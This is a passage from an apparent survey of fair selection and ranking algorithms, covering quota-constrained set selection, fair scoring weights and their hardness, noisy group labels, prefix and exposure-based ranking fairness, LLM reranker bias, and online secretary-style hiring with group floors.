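Mahabadi and colleagues let the user choose a number ε between 0 and 1. Their algorithm always satisfies the second restriction and every ceiling. On average, it fills at least 1 − ε of each floor and reaches at least 0.499 × ε of the best value. These average guarantees are half of each floor and about 25 percent of the best value when ε = 0.5, and 90 percent of each floor but only about 5 percent of the best value when ε = 0.1.

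The algorithm starts with a high-value set that may miss some floors and compares it with a set that meets them all. Their differences contain many separate chains of exchanges, each bringing in someone from an under-represented group. The algorithm repeatedly picks a chain at random, carries it out and recomputes the chains. Picking at random stops the same group from being left out every time.

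The 5 percent guarantee is relative to the best set that ignores the floors, and a large loss against that standard can be unavoidable. Suppose two posts must be filled from two applicants. Ann can do only the first post, while Bea can do either. Bea in the first post is worth 1, and every other assignment is worth 0. Filling both posts forces Bea into the second, so the total value is 0. This worst case is a poor guide to results on ordinary data. In experiments on clustering, recommendation and coverage, Mahabadi and colleagues obtained values competitive with those of a method that ignored the floors.

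The floors hold only on average over the algorithm's own random choices, which is a drawback for an employer. If a group's floor and ceiling are both one, setting ε = 0.1 leaves up to a 10 percent chance that nobody from that group gets in. So even an employer who has seen the whole pool may have only an ex interim guarantee.

Some decision makers want variety for its own sake. In *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints*, Moumoulidou, McGregor and Meliou (2021) select a fixed number of people from each group so that the two most similar people in the set are as different as possible. This problem is NP-hard even for disjoint groups, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than half of the best possible distance unless P = NP. Repeatedly adding the person farthest from everyone already chosen guarantees half when there are no quotas, but a simple adaptation to quotas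 can do arbitrarily badly with just two groups. Moumoulidou and colleagues' algorithms guarantee a quarter of the best distance for two groups and 1/(3m − 1) for m groups, which is an eighth for three.

### One scoring formula for everyone

The methods so far take the scores as given and then choose a candidate from group B with a score of 78 over one from group A with 84. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, points out that using different criteria for different groups carries legal risks, and instead looks for a single scoring formula whose top k candidates meet the bounds.

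In Cai's example, a college gives equal weight to school grades and SAT scores, and its top 500 applicants include 150 women and 30 Black applicants. The college wants at least 200 women and 50 Black applicants. It might first try weights close to equal, such as 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for the SAT, and move to 0.6 and 0.4 if nothing closer works. Among the weights that meet the bounds, Cai's method picks either those nearest the original weights or those whose selected set loses the least utility under the original formula.

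With two measures, each applicant's score follows a straight line as the weight on grades rises from 0 to 1, and two applicants can change places only where their lines cross. A thousand applicants have at most 499,500 crossing points, so the college can check the weights at and between them. The number of cases to check grows quickly with more measures.

Sometimes no choice of weights meets the bounds. An applicant who is behind k others on every measure cannot reach the top k under any weights, so a single formula may fail to meet bounds that the greedy method would meet easily. Weights chosen to suit this year's applicants may not suit next year's, so a college that publishes its weights in advance no longer has any guarantee about the head count.

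Ties cause a further problem. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, an applicant with 0.7 and 0.35 on the two measures has the same score as one with 0.8 and 0.2. If one place is left and only one of them belongs to a protected group, the tie-break can decide whether the college meets its bounds. Cai counts the weights as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties meets the bounds. But a college that breaks ties by group makes the kind of group-based choice that a single formula was supposed to avoid.

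If everyone is tied, scores don't matter and the college only has to find k people who meet all the bounds, which is the overlapping-groups problem again. Cai uses this to show that even checking whether given weights are fair is NP-hard. The proof starts from Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item. Each item becomes a group with a floor of one, and each set becomes a candidate who belongs to the groups for its items. The smallest k for which tied candidates can meet the floors is then the minimum number of sets needed.

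### Which hardness results survived October 2026?

When k is small, a college can try every combination of k tied candidates, which takes time roughly proportional to nᵏ for n candidates. Cai argues that no method can be much faster once the number of groups reaches some multiple of log n. The argument uses the *orthogonal vectors* problem, which starts with two lists of n strings of zeros and ones and asks for one string from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same position. Each string becomes a candidate, each position a group with a ceiling of one, and each list a group with a floor of one. The fair pairs of candidates are then exactly the pairs of strings that solve the problem. According to the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, no algorithm solves every case in time n²⁻ᵟ for any fixed δ > 0. The version with k lists gives Cai's bound of nᵏ⁻ᵟ.

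Researchers believed this hypothesis largely because it follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the time needed to tell whether a logical formula can be made true. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cai's result assumes neither directly. As Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), statements derived from the two hypotheses may still be true.

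*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) confirms that the orthogonal vectors hypothesis was still open in November 2026, even for two lists. It also proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers need near-exhaustive search when the strings are somewhat longer than in Cai's argument. This is evidence for the hypothesis, but ordinary programs are not limited to such circuits. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) removed another assumption that had supported bounds for orthogonal vectors with longer strings. Cai's bound still follows from its stated assumption, but there is now much less reason to believe that assumption.

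An earlier paper, *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025), argues that for a single protected group and three or more measures, finding fair weights is unlikely to take less than roughly n² steps. This relies on the 3SUM hypothesis, under which deciding whether three of n numbers add up to zero takes about that long. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reported a faster algorithm for 3SUM that Anthropic had found. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave another for integers and a deterministic one for real numbers. These algorithms do not provide a faster way to find fair weights, but they remove this reason for thinking that none exists.

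| Claim about fair scoring weights | What it rests on | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast way to check given weights with many overlapping groups | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No fast way to find weights for one group with any number of measures | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Checking weights takes about nᵏ steps with a multiple of log n groups | Orthogonal vectors hypothesis | Assumption open, but its main support is gone |
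| Finding weights for one group takes about n² steps with three or more measures | 3SUM hypothesis | Assumption refuted |
| Finding weights for one group takes at least about nᵈ⁻¹ steps with d ≥ 3 measures | A restricted model of computation | Stands within that model |

P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, remains open. The hardness of three-dimensional matching and of submodular selection depends on it, so the October results don't affect these problems either. OpenAI's algorithm for logical formulas is faster than anyone expected, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

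These barriers don't affect most employers and colleges, because they have few protected groups. With three groups there are only eight combinations of membership, and tied candidates with the same combination are interchangeable. Cai's algorithm admits everyone who scores above the tie, counts the tied candidates in each combination, and tries the possible numbers to admit from each. For a fixed number of groups and a small k, this takes time proportional to the size of the pool.

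### When group labels are wrong

All these methods assume that the decision maker knows which groups each candidate belongs to. Employers and online job platforms often have to guess, for example from surnames and addresses. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2021) shows that a quota based on such guesses can make representation worse than no quota.

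In one simulation, a decision maker chooses 100 people from a pool of 500, 40 percent of whom belong to a minority, and aims for equal numbers from the minority and the majority. Scores follow the same distribution in both groups. About 64 percent of the candidates have roughly a 60 percent chance of belonging to the minority, and the rest have about a 6 percent chance. If the decision maker assigns each person to their more likely group, about 64 percent of the pool is labeled as minority, far more than the true 40 percent.

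Choosing 100 people by score alone gives about 64 with the minority label and 36 without it. About 40 of the 100 really belong to the minority. The quota cuts the number with the minority label to 50. About 30 of these belong to the minority, as do about three of the other 50, so the total who really belong to it falls from about 40 to 33. On Mehrotra and Celis's fairness scale, where 1 is perfect, fairness drops from about 0.81 without a quota to below 0.7 with the strictest one.

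Their repair is to count probabilities instead of labels. Let qᵢ be the probability that candidate i belongs to the minority, and let xᵢ be 1 if the candidate gets a place and 0 otherwise. For n places, the method maximizes the total score subject to

L − δn ≤ Σ qᵢxᵢ ≤ U + δn,

with a similar condition for every other group. L and U are the group's floor and ceiling, and δ is a small allowance for error. In the simulation, meeting the target takes about 81 people with the minority label and 19 without it. The method scored above 0.92, which corresponds to a split of roughly 54 to 46.

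Even with two groups, deciding whether any set meets these conditions exactly is NP-hard, because each candidate may now count as a different fraction of a person. Mehrotra and Celis therefore let xᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that computers solve quickly. With p groups, the solution they use contains at most p fractional values, so rounding these up selects at most p more people than planned.

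The probabilities also need to account for the scores. If one group scores lower on average, perhaps because the evaluators are biased, then among people with the same label, the high scorers are more likely to belong to the other group. In a second simulation, Mehrotra and Celis gave Black candidates unfairly low scores and randomly flipped more and more of the race labels. The fairness score stayed above 0.94 when the probabilities were based on each person's full record, but fell towards 0.74, the level with no constraint, when they were based on the label alone.

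The theoretical guarantee is useful only for large selections. Under it, with probability at least 1 − 4p·exp(−δ²n/3), the total score is at least as high as the best possible with correct labels, and each group's count misses its bounds by at most p + 2δn. With two groups and δ = 0.1, this probability reaches 95 percent only when there are more than 1,500 places, and the permitted error is then about 300 people. For 100 places and the same δ, the formula gives a probability below zero, so the guarantee does not explain the good results in the simulations. It also assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that errors for different candidates are independent.

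The employer with four places can do little about wrong labels, whatever method of counting it uses. Suppose it hires two applicants correctly labelled A and two labelled B, and each B label has an independent 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that it has actually hired two Bs is only 64 percent.

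## How is a whole ranking made fair, not only the selected set?

In the set with two Bs from the pool of ten, the As scored 95 and 90 and the Bs scored 88 and 78, so ranking by score puts both As first. The order makes no difference if all four get jobs. But if the four are a shortlist and a manager interviews only the top two, the manager never meets anyone from group B, although half the shortlist belongs to it.

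Job sites have this problem with every search, because they return long lists and don't know how far down each recruiter will read. One approach makes the list fair at every point where a reader might stop. Another estimates how much attention each position attracts and divides that attention fairly among the candidates.

### Bounds on every prefix

The first k places of a ranking form a *prefix*. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, apply representation bounds to every prefix. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if candidate i gets place j and 0 otherwise, and let Wᵢⱼ be the value of having candidate i there. The problem is to

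maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to Lₖ ≤ (group members in the first k places) ≤ Uₖ for every k and every group.

A common choice for Wᵢⱼ is the candidate's score multiplied by a weight that falls with each place, such as 1/log₂(1 + j). The first four places have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. The two-B shortlist in score order has a weighted total of 229.4. If the employer wants at least one B in the top two, the best order is 95, 88, 90, 78, with a weighted total of 229.1. The unweighted total is still 351 because the people are the same.

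When groups are disjoint and the bounds are all ceilings, a greedy method finds the best ranking. It fills each place in turn with the highest-scoring remaining candidate who would not break a ceiling. This works because a good candidate adds more value in a high place than a weaker one would, which holds whenever value is a score multiplied by a falling weight. With two groups, a floor for B is the same as a ceiling for A, so the greedy method covers that case too.

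Floors for several groups require planning ahead. If groups B and C must each have a candidate in the top two, putting a candidate from group A first makes that impossible. For floors and ceilings on disjoint groups, Celis and colleagues therefore use minimum-cost flow, which gives an exact answer in polynomial time.

Percentages need rounding at each prefix, as they do for a set. The counts must also be cumulative. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) points out that separate quotas for separate stretches of the list could leave a group out of the upper part altogether.

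As with sets, even deciding whether any ranking meets the ceilings is NP-hard if candidates can belong to three or more groups. An exact method can track how many people the list has taken from each combination of groups, but in *Optimal Fair Ranking*, Parletta and Napoli judge it impractical with more than two or three attributes.

Celis and colleagues also give a fast approximation for rankings that have ceilings but no floors. It requires that, for each place, the number of candidates whose groups' ceilings all rise there is at least the length of the list. If nobody belongs to more than Δ groups, the method guarantees at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best value. It can exceed a ceiling, but by no more than a factor of two.

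The method considers every pairing of a candidate with a place, from highest value to lowest, and accepts each pairing that breaks no rule. If each candidate belongs to at most Δ groups, one acceptance can block at most Δ + 2 pairings from the best ranking: one with the same candidate, one with the same place, and one for each of the candidate's groups. The method then fills any gaps, and may break the ceilings in doing so. For people classified by gender, ethnicity and age, the ranking is guaranteed at least a fifth of the best value, but four people from a group could appear where the ceiling is two. Celis and colleagues expect much better results in practice, because the worst cases require very valuable candidates who belong to many groups.

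Some employers prefer to change an existing ranking as little as possible. In *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints*, Ando and Yokoi (2026) count the pairs of candidates whose order changes and give a greedy method that minimizes that number. Suppose the employer wants one B in the top two and two in the top four of the pool of ten. The best permitted pair is 95 and 88, and the best permitted four are 95, 90, 88 and 78. Each set contains the one before it, so the method lists the candidates in blocks and keeps the original order within each block: 95 and 88, then 90 and 78, then everyone else. This changes the order of only three pairs. The method also handles quotas within quotas, as long as the rules for successive prefixes ensure that each best set contains the one before it.

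Combining several rankings under such rules is harder. Without quotas, combining two interviewers' rankings is easy, because either ranking minimizes the total number of disagreements with both. Ando and Yokoi prove that adding a quota for the top k makes even this two-interviewer problem NP-hard. Their methods still guarantee a total close to twice the minimum when the quota applies to a single value of k, and 2.881 times the minimum when quotas apply to several.

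### Letting a statistical test set the minimums

Prefix bounds require someone to choose a number for every place. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, calculate all the numbers from a single target share, p, for one protected group. They compare the list with one made by tossing a coin for each place, where the coin gives the place to the protected group with probability p. A prefix of k places with b protected candidates passes if

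F(b; k, p) > α,

where F is the probability of b or fewer successes in k tosses and α is a small number such as 0.1. A list is fair if every prefix passes.

Suppose B is the protected group, p is 0.5 and α is 0.1. The chance of no Bs in four tosses is 6.3 percent, which is below α, so a top four without a B fails. The chance of no Bs in three tosses is 12.5 percent, so a top three without a B passes. The same calculation gives the minimum number of Bs for each prefix of a ten-place list.

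| Places from the top | Minimum number of Bs | Chance of that number or fewer | Chance of a smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | – |
| 3 | 0 | 12.5% | – |
| 4 | 1 | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 2 | 22.7% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 9 | 3 | 25.4% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 17.2% | 5.5% |

The FA\*IR algorithm sorts each group by score and merges the two lists. At each place it takes the best remaining B if the table requires one, and otherwise the best remaining person from either group. If every B in the pool of ten had scored ten points less, the top four by score would all be As. The algorithm would move the B with 78 above the A with 80 and change nothing else. Zehlike and colleagues measure the harm by the person who loses most, here the A with 80, who would rank below someone with two points fewer.

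Searches on XING, a German job platform, from January 2017 illustrate the test. The top ten for "economist" had a woman first and then nine men. For "copywriter", the only woman was seventh. With women as the protected group and p = 0.4, the copywriter list fails at the fifth place and the economist list at the ninth. The list for "market research analyst" had only two men. With men as the protected group, it passes at p = 0.4 but fails at p = 0.5, which requires three.

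Testing every prefix raises the chance of rejecting a fair list. Each test has at most a 10 percent chance of rejecting a list made by fair coin tosses, but the list must pass every test. With the minimums in the table, a fair ten-place list fails at least one test 12.9 percent of the time, and this rate grows with the length of the list.

A stricter threshold for each prefix, α_c, brings the overall failure rate back to 10 percent. The standard correction for independent tests would make the threshold too strict, because the prefixes overlap and tend to fail together. Zehlike and colleagues instead work down the list, tracking the probability of each possible count among lists that have passed so far. This gives the overall failure rate for any threshold, and they search for the threshold that gives the desired rate. For p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.0313 for 40 places and 0.0096 for 1,000.

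For a short list, there may be no threshold that gives exactly the desired failure rate, because the required number of Bs must be a whole number. With ten places and p = 0.5, lowering the threshold reduces the failure rate in steps, from 12.9 percent to 11.1 percent and then to 7.5 percent. An employer who wants a rate of at most 10 percent could use a threshold of 0.06, which requires the first B by fifth place instead of fourth.

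The test therefore has little effect on short lists. At p = 0.4, which is group B's share of the pool of ten, even the uncorrected version allows four As in the first four places. The test also checks each list separately. A site that always put Bs in the fourth, seventh and ninth places would pass the uncorrected test every time, even though Bs would get 30 percent of the places and the coin would have given them half.

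Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich note in *Fairness in Ranking, Part II* that a very high p can also fill the top places with protected candidates. That makes sense only if the scores are badly wrong, and in that case they doubt whether one should repair the ranking rather than discard it.

### Sharing out exposure

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) measures attention instead of counting people as prefix rules do. It gives place j a weight vⱼ, ideally the fraction of readers who look at that place. A candidate's *exposure* is the weight of their place, or the average weight if a lottery decides the place.

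Suppose we rank four applicants by their probability of suiting an employer. Two from group A have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, and two from group B have 0.78 and 0.77, so group B is on average 2.5 percent less relevant. With the logarithmic weights used earlier, the applicants from group A get exposures of 1 and 0.63, and those from group B get 0.50 and 0.43. Group B's average exposure is 0.47, which is 43 percent less than group A's 0.82.

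No single order of these four people gives both groups the same exposure, so Singh and Joachims use a lottery over rankings. Twenty candidates have more than 10¹⁸ possible orders, far too many to assign a probability to each. It is enough to find Pᵢⱼ, the probability that candidate i gets place j, which needs only 400 numbers. If uᵢ is the candidate's relevance, the problem is to

maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢPᵢⱼvⱼ,

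subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 for each candidate and for each place, and to a fairness condition. Equal average exposure for the two groups is a linear condition on the Pᵢⱼ, so the whole problem is a linear program that computers solve quickly.

One solution for the four applicants puts the better applicant from each group in the top two places and the other two in third and fourth. Within each pair, either applicant has a 50 percent chance of ranking higher. Average exposure is then 0.64 in both groups, and expected utility falls by only 0.3 percent.

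The employer still needs actual lists. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any such table of probabilities is a mixture of complete rankings. To find them, the employer picks a ranking that puts everyone in a place they have some chance of getting and gives it a probability equal to the smallest of those chances. The employer then subtracts that amount from each of those chances and repeats the process until nothing is left. For N candidates, (N − 1)² + 1 rankings are always enough. In this example, two are enough: A, B, B, A half the time and B, A, A, B the other half, with the better member of each group always ahead of the weaker one.

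The mixture isn't unique. Alternating A, B, A, B with B, A, B, A gives each candidate the same chance of each position as the first pair of rankings does. But the group in first place gets 41 percent more exposure than the other in each of these lists, compared with 27 percent more in the first pair. The two lotteries are equivalent in the linear program, but the difference might matter to a recruiter who sees only one list.

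Equal exposure does not depend on how relevant people are. In a six-person example, Singh and Joachims found that equal exposure reduced utility by 0.4 percent when the women were slightly less relevant than the men. When they cut the women's relevance almost to zero, the solution stayed the same, so roughly every second person on the list was unsuitable.

Two possible fairness conditions take relevance into account. The first makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. The second makes the average rate at which readers click on a group's members, which depends on both exposure and relevance, proportional to the group's average relevance. The first condition can be impossible to satisfy. With four places, two members of group A can get at most 1.75 times the exposure of two members of group B, so no ranking works if the As are twice as relevant. Adding people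 from neither group to the list widens the range of possible exposure ratios.

A ranking that is fair between groups can still be unfair to individuals. In the lottery above, the member of group A with a relevance of 0.79 gets an exposure of 0.47, while the member of group B with a relevance of 0.78 gets 0.82. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this problem and suggest treating each person as a group of one, which makes exposure proportional to individual relevance.

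### Balancing attention over many rankings

A site that runs thousands of searches can make up for an uneven list later. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, ask that each person's total attention over a series of rankings be proportional to their total relevance. They call this *amortized* fairness, and measure departures from it by

unfairness = Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|,

where Aᵢ is the attention person i has received so far and Rᵢ is the attention they deserved, both as shares of the total for each search.

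In the four-person example, the top and last applicants each deserve 25 percent of the attention, but the top applicant gets 39 percent and the last gets 17 percent. Unfairness after one search is 0.27. Showing the same order in a second search would double it to 0.54. Reversing the order instead reduces it to 0.23 and lowers the ranking's quality by about 1 percent.

Biega and colleagues make this choice by solving an integer program at each search, without knowing what searches will follow. The program minimizes the running total of unfairness, subject to a floor on ranking quality. They tested it on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance. Unfairness rose steadily with every search when they ranked by rating alone, but stopped growing when they reordered the listings with no quality floor.

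Individuals may have to wait a long time for their share of attention. In one test, the first place got all the attention, as on a ride-hailing app that offers one driver. Unfairness then returned to nearly zero only about once every n searches, where n is the number of listings (3,944 in Boston). A quality floor can also prevent any correction. In simulated data where relevance fell exponentially down the list, any floor of 50 percent or more left the ranking by relevance unchanged.

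### Every list, or only the average?

Prefix bounds and the FA\*IR test give ex post guarantees, which hold in each list a recruiter sees if there are enough candidates from each group. Exposure and amortized methods do not guarantee fairness in any particular list. For example, a lottery between A, A, B, B and B, B, A, A equalizes the groups' average exposure, but each list ranks all of one group above the other.

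| Approach | What holds in every list | What holds only on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix bounds | Group counts at every stopping point | – |
| FA\*IR | A minimum for the protected group at every stopping point | – |
| Exposure lottery | – | Each group's share of exposure |
| Amortized attention | A minimum ranking quality | Each person's share of attention, as nearly as the quality floor allows |

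Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich attribute the difference between prefix tests and exposure methods to compensation. An exposure method can let better positions elsewhere make up for a poor one, but a prefix test rejects a list if any prefix fails, whatever comes later.

But a ranking can pass a prefix test without giving fair exposure. A ten-place list with Bs in the fourth, seventh and ninth places passes the uncorrected test at p = 0.5, but with logarithmic weights the Bs get 29 percent less exposure on average than the As. Exposure rules, like other constraints on averages, suit a site with constant traffic, while a prefix rule is safer for an employer who runs a single search.

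### Do the position weights describe real attention?

Exposure methods depend on accurate position weights, but many studies assume the weights. *What's in a Query* (2025) notes that several earlier papers used the logarithmic form. The wrong weights can undo the fairness guarantee. Suppose a list has three As with slightly different scores and one B. With logarithmic weights, the linear program equalizes average exposure by putting the B second 97 percent of the time and first 3 percent. If employers contact only the person at the top, the B gets 3 percent of the attention instead of a quarter.

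*Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) lists several ways for sites to measure attention: eye-tracking, experiments that swap results between positions, and methods that infer it from past changes to a ranking. But Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, object that these measurements depend heavily on page design, which many platforms change automatically. Images and highlighted text also draw readers to particular items wherever they rank. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) addresses this by making the lottery less likely to show rankings whose exposure nobody can estimate, such as those with a visually striking outlier. This limits the damage from a bad estimate but also restricts the choice of rankings.

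A deeper objection is that candidates want jobs or income, not exposure. Patro and colleagues point out that employers may discriminate among the people they see, and that exposure doesn't help an applicant once the job is no longer open. Early exposure can also bring clicks that raise a person's later rankings, so people with equal total exposure may still have unequal opportunities. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) proposes balancing the income that rankings produce, since the same exposure can earn different people different amounts. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) makes a similar point about matching platforms, where users may leave even if they get a fair share of exposure. These aims are closer to what people care about, but a site has to predict income or departures before it can balance them.

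Exposure rules can also reward manipulation. If every listing is entitled to a share of exposure, a seller who posts the same item twice gets two shares. Patro and colleagues warn that near-duplicates may be hard to detect. Adding up exposure by seller instead of by listing would help, but only if the site can tell who is behind each listing.

### Rankings from trained models and language models

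The methods described so far rearrange a list after a model has scored the candidates. Newer work trains the model to produce fairer lists. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) adds fairness in the first K places to the training objective and offers a theoretical guarantee for those places. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) treats both usefulness and fairness as functions of the exposure each item receives, so the same training method can serve either goal.

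Language models add a new source of unfairness when they rank a whole list at once, because their output can depend on the order of the candidates in the prompt. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) tested models on the same candidates in different orders and found that evening out exposure does not necessarily make the rankings consistent. For example, if a model always gave the top rank to the first candidate in the prompt, shuffling the prompt would give everyone equal expected exposure, but the ranking would contain no information about quality.

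Random ordering doesn't guarantee balance between groups. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) studied the ranking of documents that a language model reads before it answers a question. Random ordering designed to give relevant documents equal exposure still left the protected group with little exposure. The balance improved when the method also took group representation into account.

In hiring, the scores may be too inaccurate for any of these methods to repair. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built sets of résumés in which the better candidate was known. Many models did not consistently choose that candidate. They also did not reliably abstain when candidates were equally qualified, and they selected demographic groups at different rates, sometimes in favor of historically marginalized ones. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026)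 adds that a ranker can do well on a standard measure of overall quality while systematically moving one demographic group down. A prefix rule could correct the group counts in such a list, but it would still take the highest-scoring people from each group, even when the scores ranked weaker candidates first.

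## What can be guaranteed when candidates arrive one at a time?

The methods for choosing or ranking a fair set all start from a complete list of candidates. An employer who must answer each applicant on the spot has no such list, so they cannot be sure of finding the best set. Researchers therefore study an online method's *competitive ratio*, the share of some benchmark's value that it can guarantee in the worst case. Some papers report the inverse, so a guarantee of one half appears as 2. The employers in this section see candidates in whatever order they arrive, unlike the employer studied by Aminian and colleagues, who chooses whom to interview next.

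### The secretary and the prophet

In the *secretary problem*, an employer with one vacancy knows how many candidates will come but nothing about their quality. They arrive in random order, and the employer wants to hire the best one. As Stoyanovich and colleagues recount, Lindley and Dynkin showed in the early 1960s that the best strategy is to reject the first 1/e (about 37 percent) of the candidates and then hire the first one who is better than all of those. These rejected candidates are a *warm-up*, from which the employer learns what a good score looks like.

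To see where 1/e comes from, let x be the fraction of the arrival period that the warm-up takes. If the best candidate arrives at a later time t, the employer hires them only if the best of the earlier arrivals came during the warm-up, which has probability x/t. Summing over all t from x to 1 gives a success rate of −x ln x, which is highest at x = 1/e, where it also equals 1/e. With ten candidates, rejecting the first three finds the best one about 40 percent of the time. The main risk is that the best candidate arrives during the warm-up, because nobody can then beat the standard and the employer has to take the last candidate or leave the post empty.

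In the *prophet problem*, the employer knows the probability distribution of each candidate's value, but the candidates may come in any order. The benchmark is a "prophet" who sees every value and takes the highest. The employer can always get at least half of the prophet's expected value, E[max]. One way is to set a threshold T at half of E[max] and hire the first candidate who reaches it. If p is the probability that somebody does, the employer's expected value is at least

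pT + (1 − p)(E[max] − T) = T.

The first term is the threshold value of each hire. The second is the value candidates offer above the threshold, which the employer can collect whenever the post is still open. The post is open with probability at least 1 − p.

*Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (Arsenis and Kleinberg, 2022) shows with two candidates that no rule can guarantee more than half of the prophet's expected value. Suppose the first candidate is certainly worth 1, and the second has a 1 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The employer's expected value is 1 whichever candidate it chooses, while the prophet's is 1.99.

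### A warm-up for each group

Stoyanovich and colleagues extend the secretary problem to selecting K candidates, with a minimum and maximum number from each group. Their method runs a separate search in each group to fill its minimum and a shared search to fill the remaining places, which they call slack.

1. In each group of nᵢ people, reject the first nᵢ/e and remember their best scores, as many as the group's floor.
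2. Accept later members who beat the lowest remembered score, crossing off one score each time, until the group reaches its floor.
3. Give the slack places to people from any group below its ceiling if they beat a standard set by the first N/e of all N candidates.
4. If a group has only as many people left to come as it still needs, accept them all. Do the same when the remaining eligible candidates are only just enough to fill the K places.

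The last step ensures that the final selection meets the floors, but it requires knowing how many people from each group will apply. Stoyanovich and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in hiring, because applicants often declare their gender or race before interviews.

Their example is a stream of twelve items, six blue and six red, with the scores 6, 4, 1, 8, 3, 2, 2, 1, 9, 5, 7 and 5. The task is to pick three, with one or two of each color. The first two blue items score 6 and 1, which sets the blue standard at 6, so the method accepts the next blue item, an 8. The first two red items score 4 and 3, so the method then rejects a red 2 and accepts the red 9. One slack place remains, with a standard of 8, the best of the first four scores. No later item beats 8, so the method has to take the final item, a 5. The total is 22, compared with 24 for the best permitted set.

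A decision maker who can keep a short waiting list can still select items seen during the warm-up. The waiting-list method keeps the best items seen so far in each group, up to the group's ceiling. It stops once each group has produced enough good items after its warm-up and the lists together hold at least K items. It then applies the greedy method to the lists. In the example, it stops at the ninth item, when the blue list holds 6 and 8 and the red list holds 4 and 9, and picks 9, 8 and 6 for a total of 23. It misses the 7 that arrives two items later. Stopping early can occasionally leave it with a worse set than the version without a list would select.

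The group-by-group standard also helps in the pool of ten. There, the employer passed over the first two Bs, who scored 78 and 70, and ended up with the Bs who scored 88 and 60. Under the group-by-group method, the warm-up for a group of four is one person, so the employer remembers only one score, 78, although it needs two people. It accepts the 70 because the second slot is empty, and then the 88 because it is higher than 78. The two hires total 158 points, ten more than the 148 from the earlier approach.

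For the places that floors reserve, Stoyanovich and colleagues use an earlier result that guarantees at least 1/e of the best possible value. They state the same figure for the slack places, subject to the bounds, but do not prove it separately. The ratio compares the selected set with the best set that meets the same floors and ceilings, so it does not measure any value lost by imposing the floors.

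### Why one shared standard hurts the lower-scoring group

Suppose everyone in group A scores below everyone in group B, and the employer needs one person from each. If it uses a single warm-up for everybody, it sets its standard at a B's score. No A can reach that, so the employer rejects every A until only one is left, whom it must accept. Because the order is random, the last A is no better than an average A, so the employer meets its quota but passes over the strongest people in the group the quota was meant to help.

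Stoyanovich and colleagues tested this on 5,000 As, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 5,000 Bs, with scores spread between 0.5 and 1. They selected between 2 and 100 people, half from each group. With a shared warm-up, the selected As were always further from the best available As than the selected Bs were from the best Bs. When the employer selects two people, an average A scores 0.25 and the best A almost 0.5, so the employer gets about half the score it could have got from group A. Separate warm-ups made the results for the two groups comparable.

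They also used the 400 richest Americans of 2016, 27 of them women, and selected two women and two men by net worth in each of 100 random orders. The waiting-list method often matched the best permitted set. Without the list, results were generally reasonable but varied widely when the search reached the end of the stream and had to take whoever was left. Cutting the warm-up to a quarter or a sixteenth of its usual length often gave similar quality after far fewer candidates, so a warm-up of 37 percent may be longer than an employer needs.

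Small groups make the outcome less predictable. In a test with 10,000 candidates and ten places shared in proportion to group size, the variance of the method's accuracy was 0.080 when the lower-scoring group made up a tenth of the pool and 0.019 when it made up half. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the best permitted set. At a tenth of the pool, the group has only one place, filled by a single secretary-style search. The waiting list largely removed the difference in variance.

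### Candidates comparable only within a group

Methods that set separate standards for each group still add up scores across groups at the end, which assumes the scores are comparable. *Fairness and Bias in Online Selection* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. In its model, an employer with one vacancy can rank candidates within a group but cannot compare candidates from different groups, perhaps because their education or experience differs too much. The employer has only a probability pⱼ that the best candidate of group j is the best overall.

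The optimal method gives each group a waiting time tⱼ, measured as a fraction of the arrival period. The employer hires the first person who arrives after their own group's waiting time and is the best of that group so far. For two groups with p₁ ≥ p₂, the optimal times are

t₂ = 1 − p₂ and t₁ = t₂ × e^(p₂/p₁ − 1).

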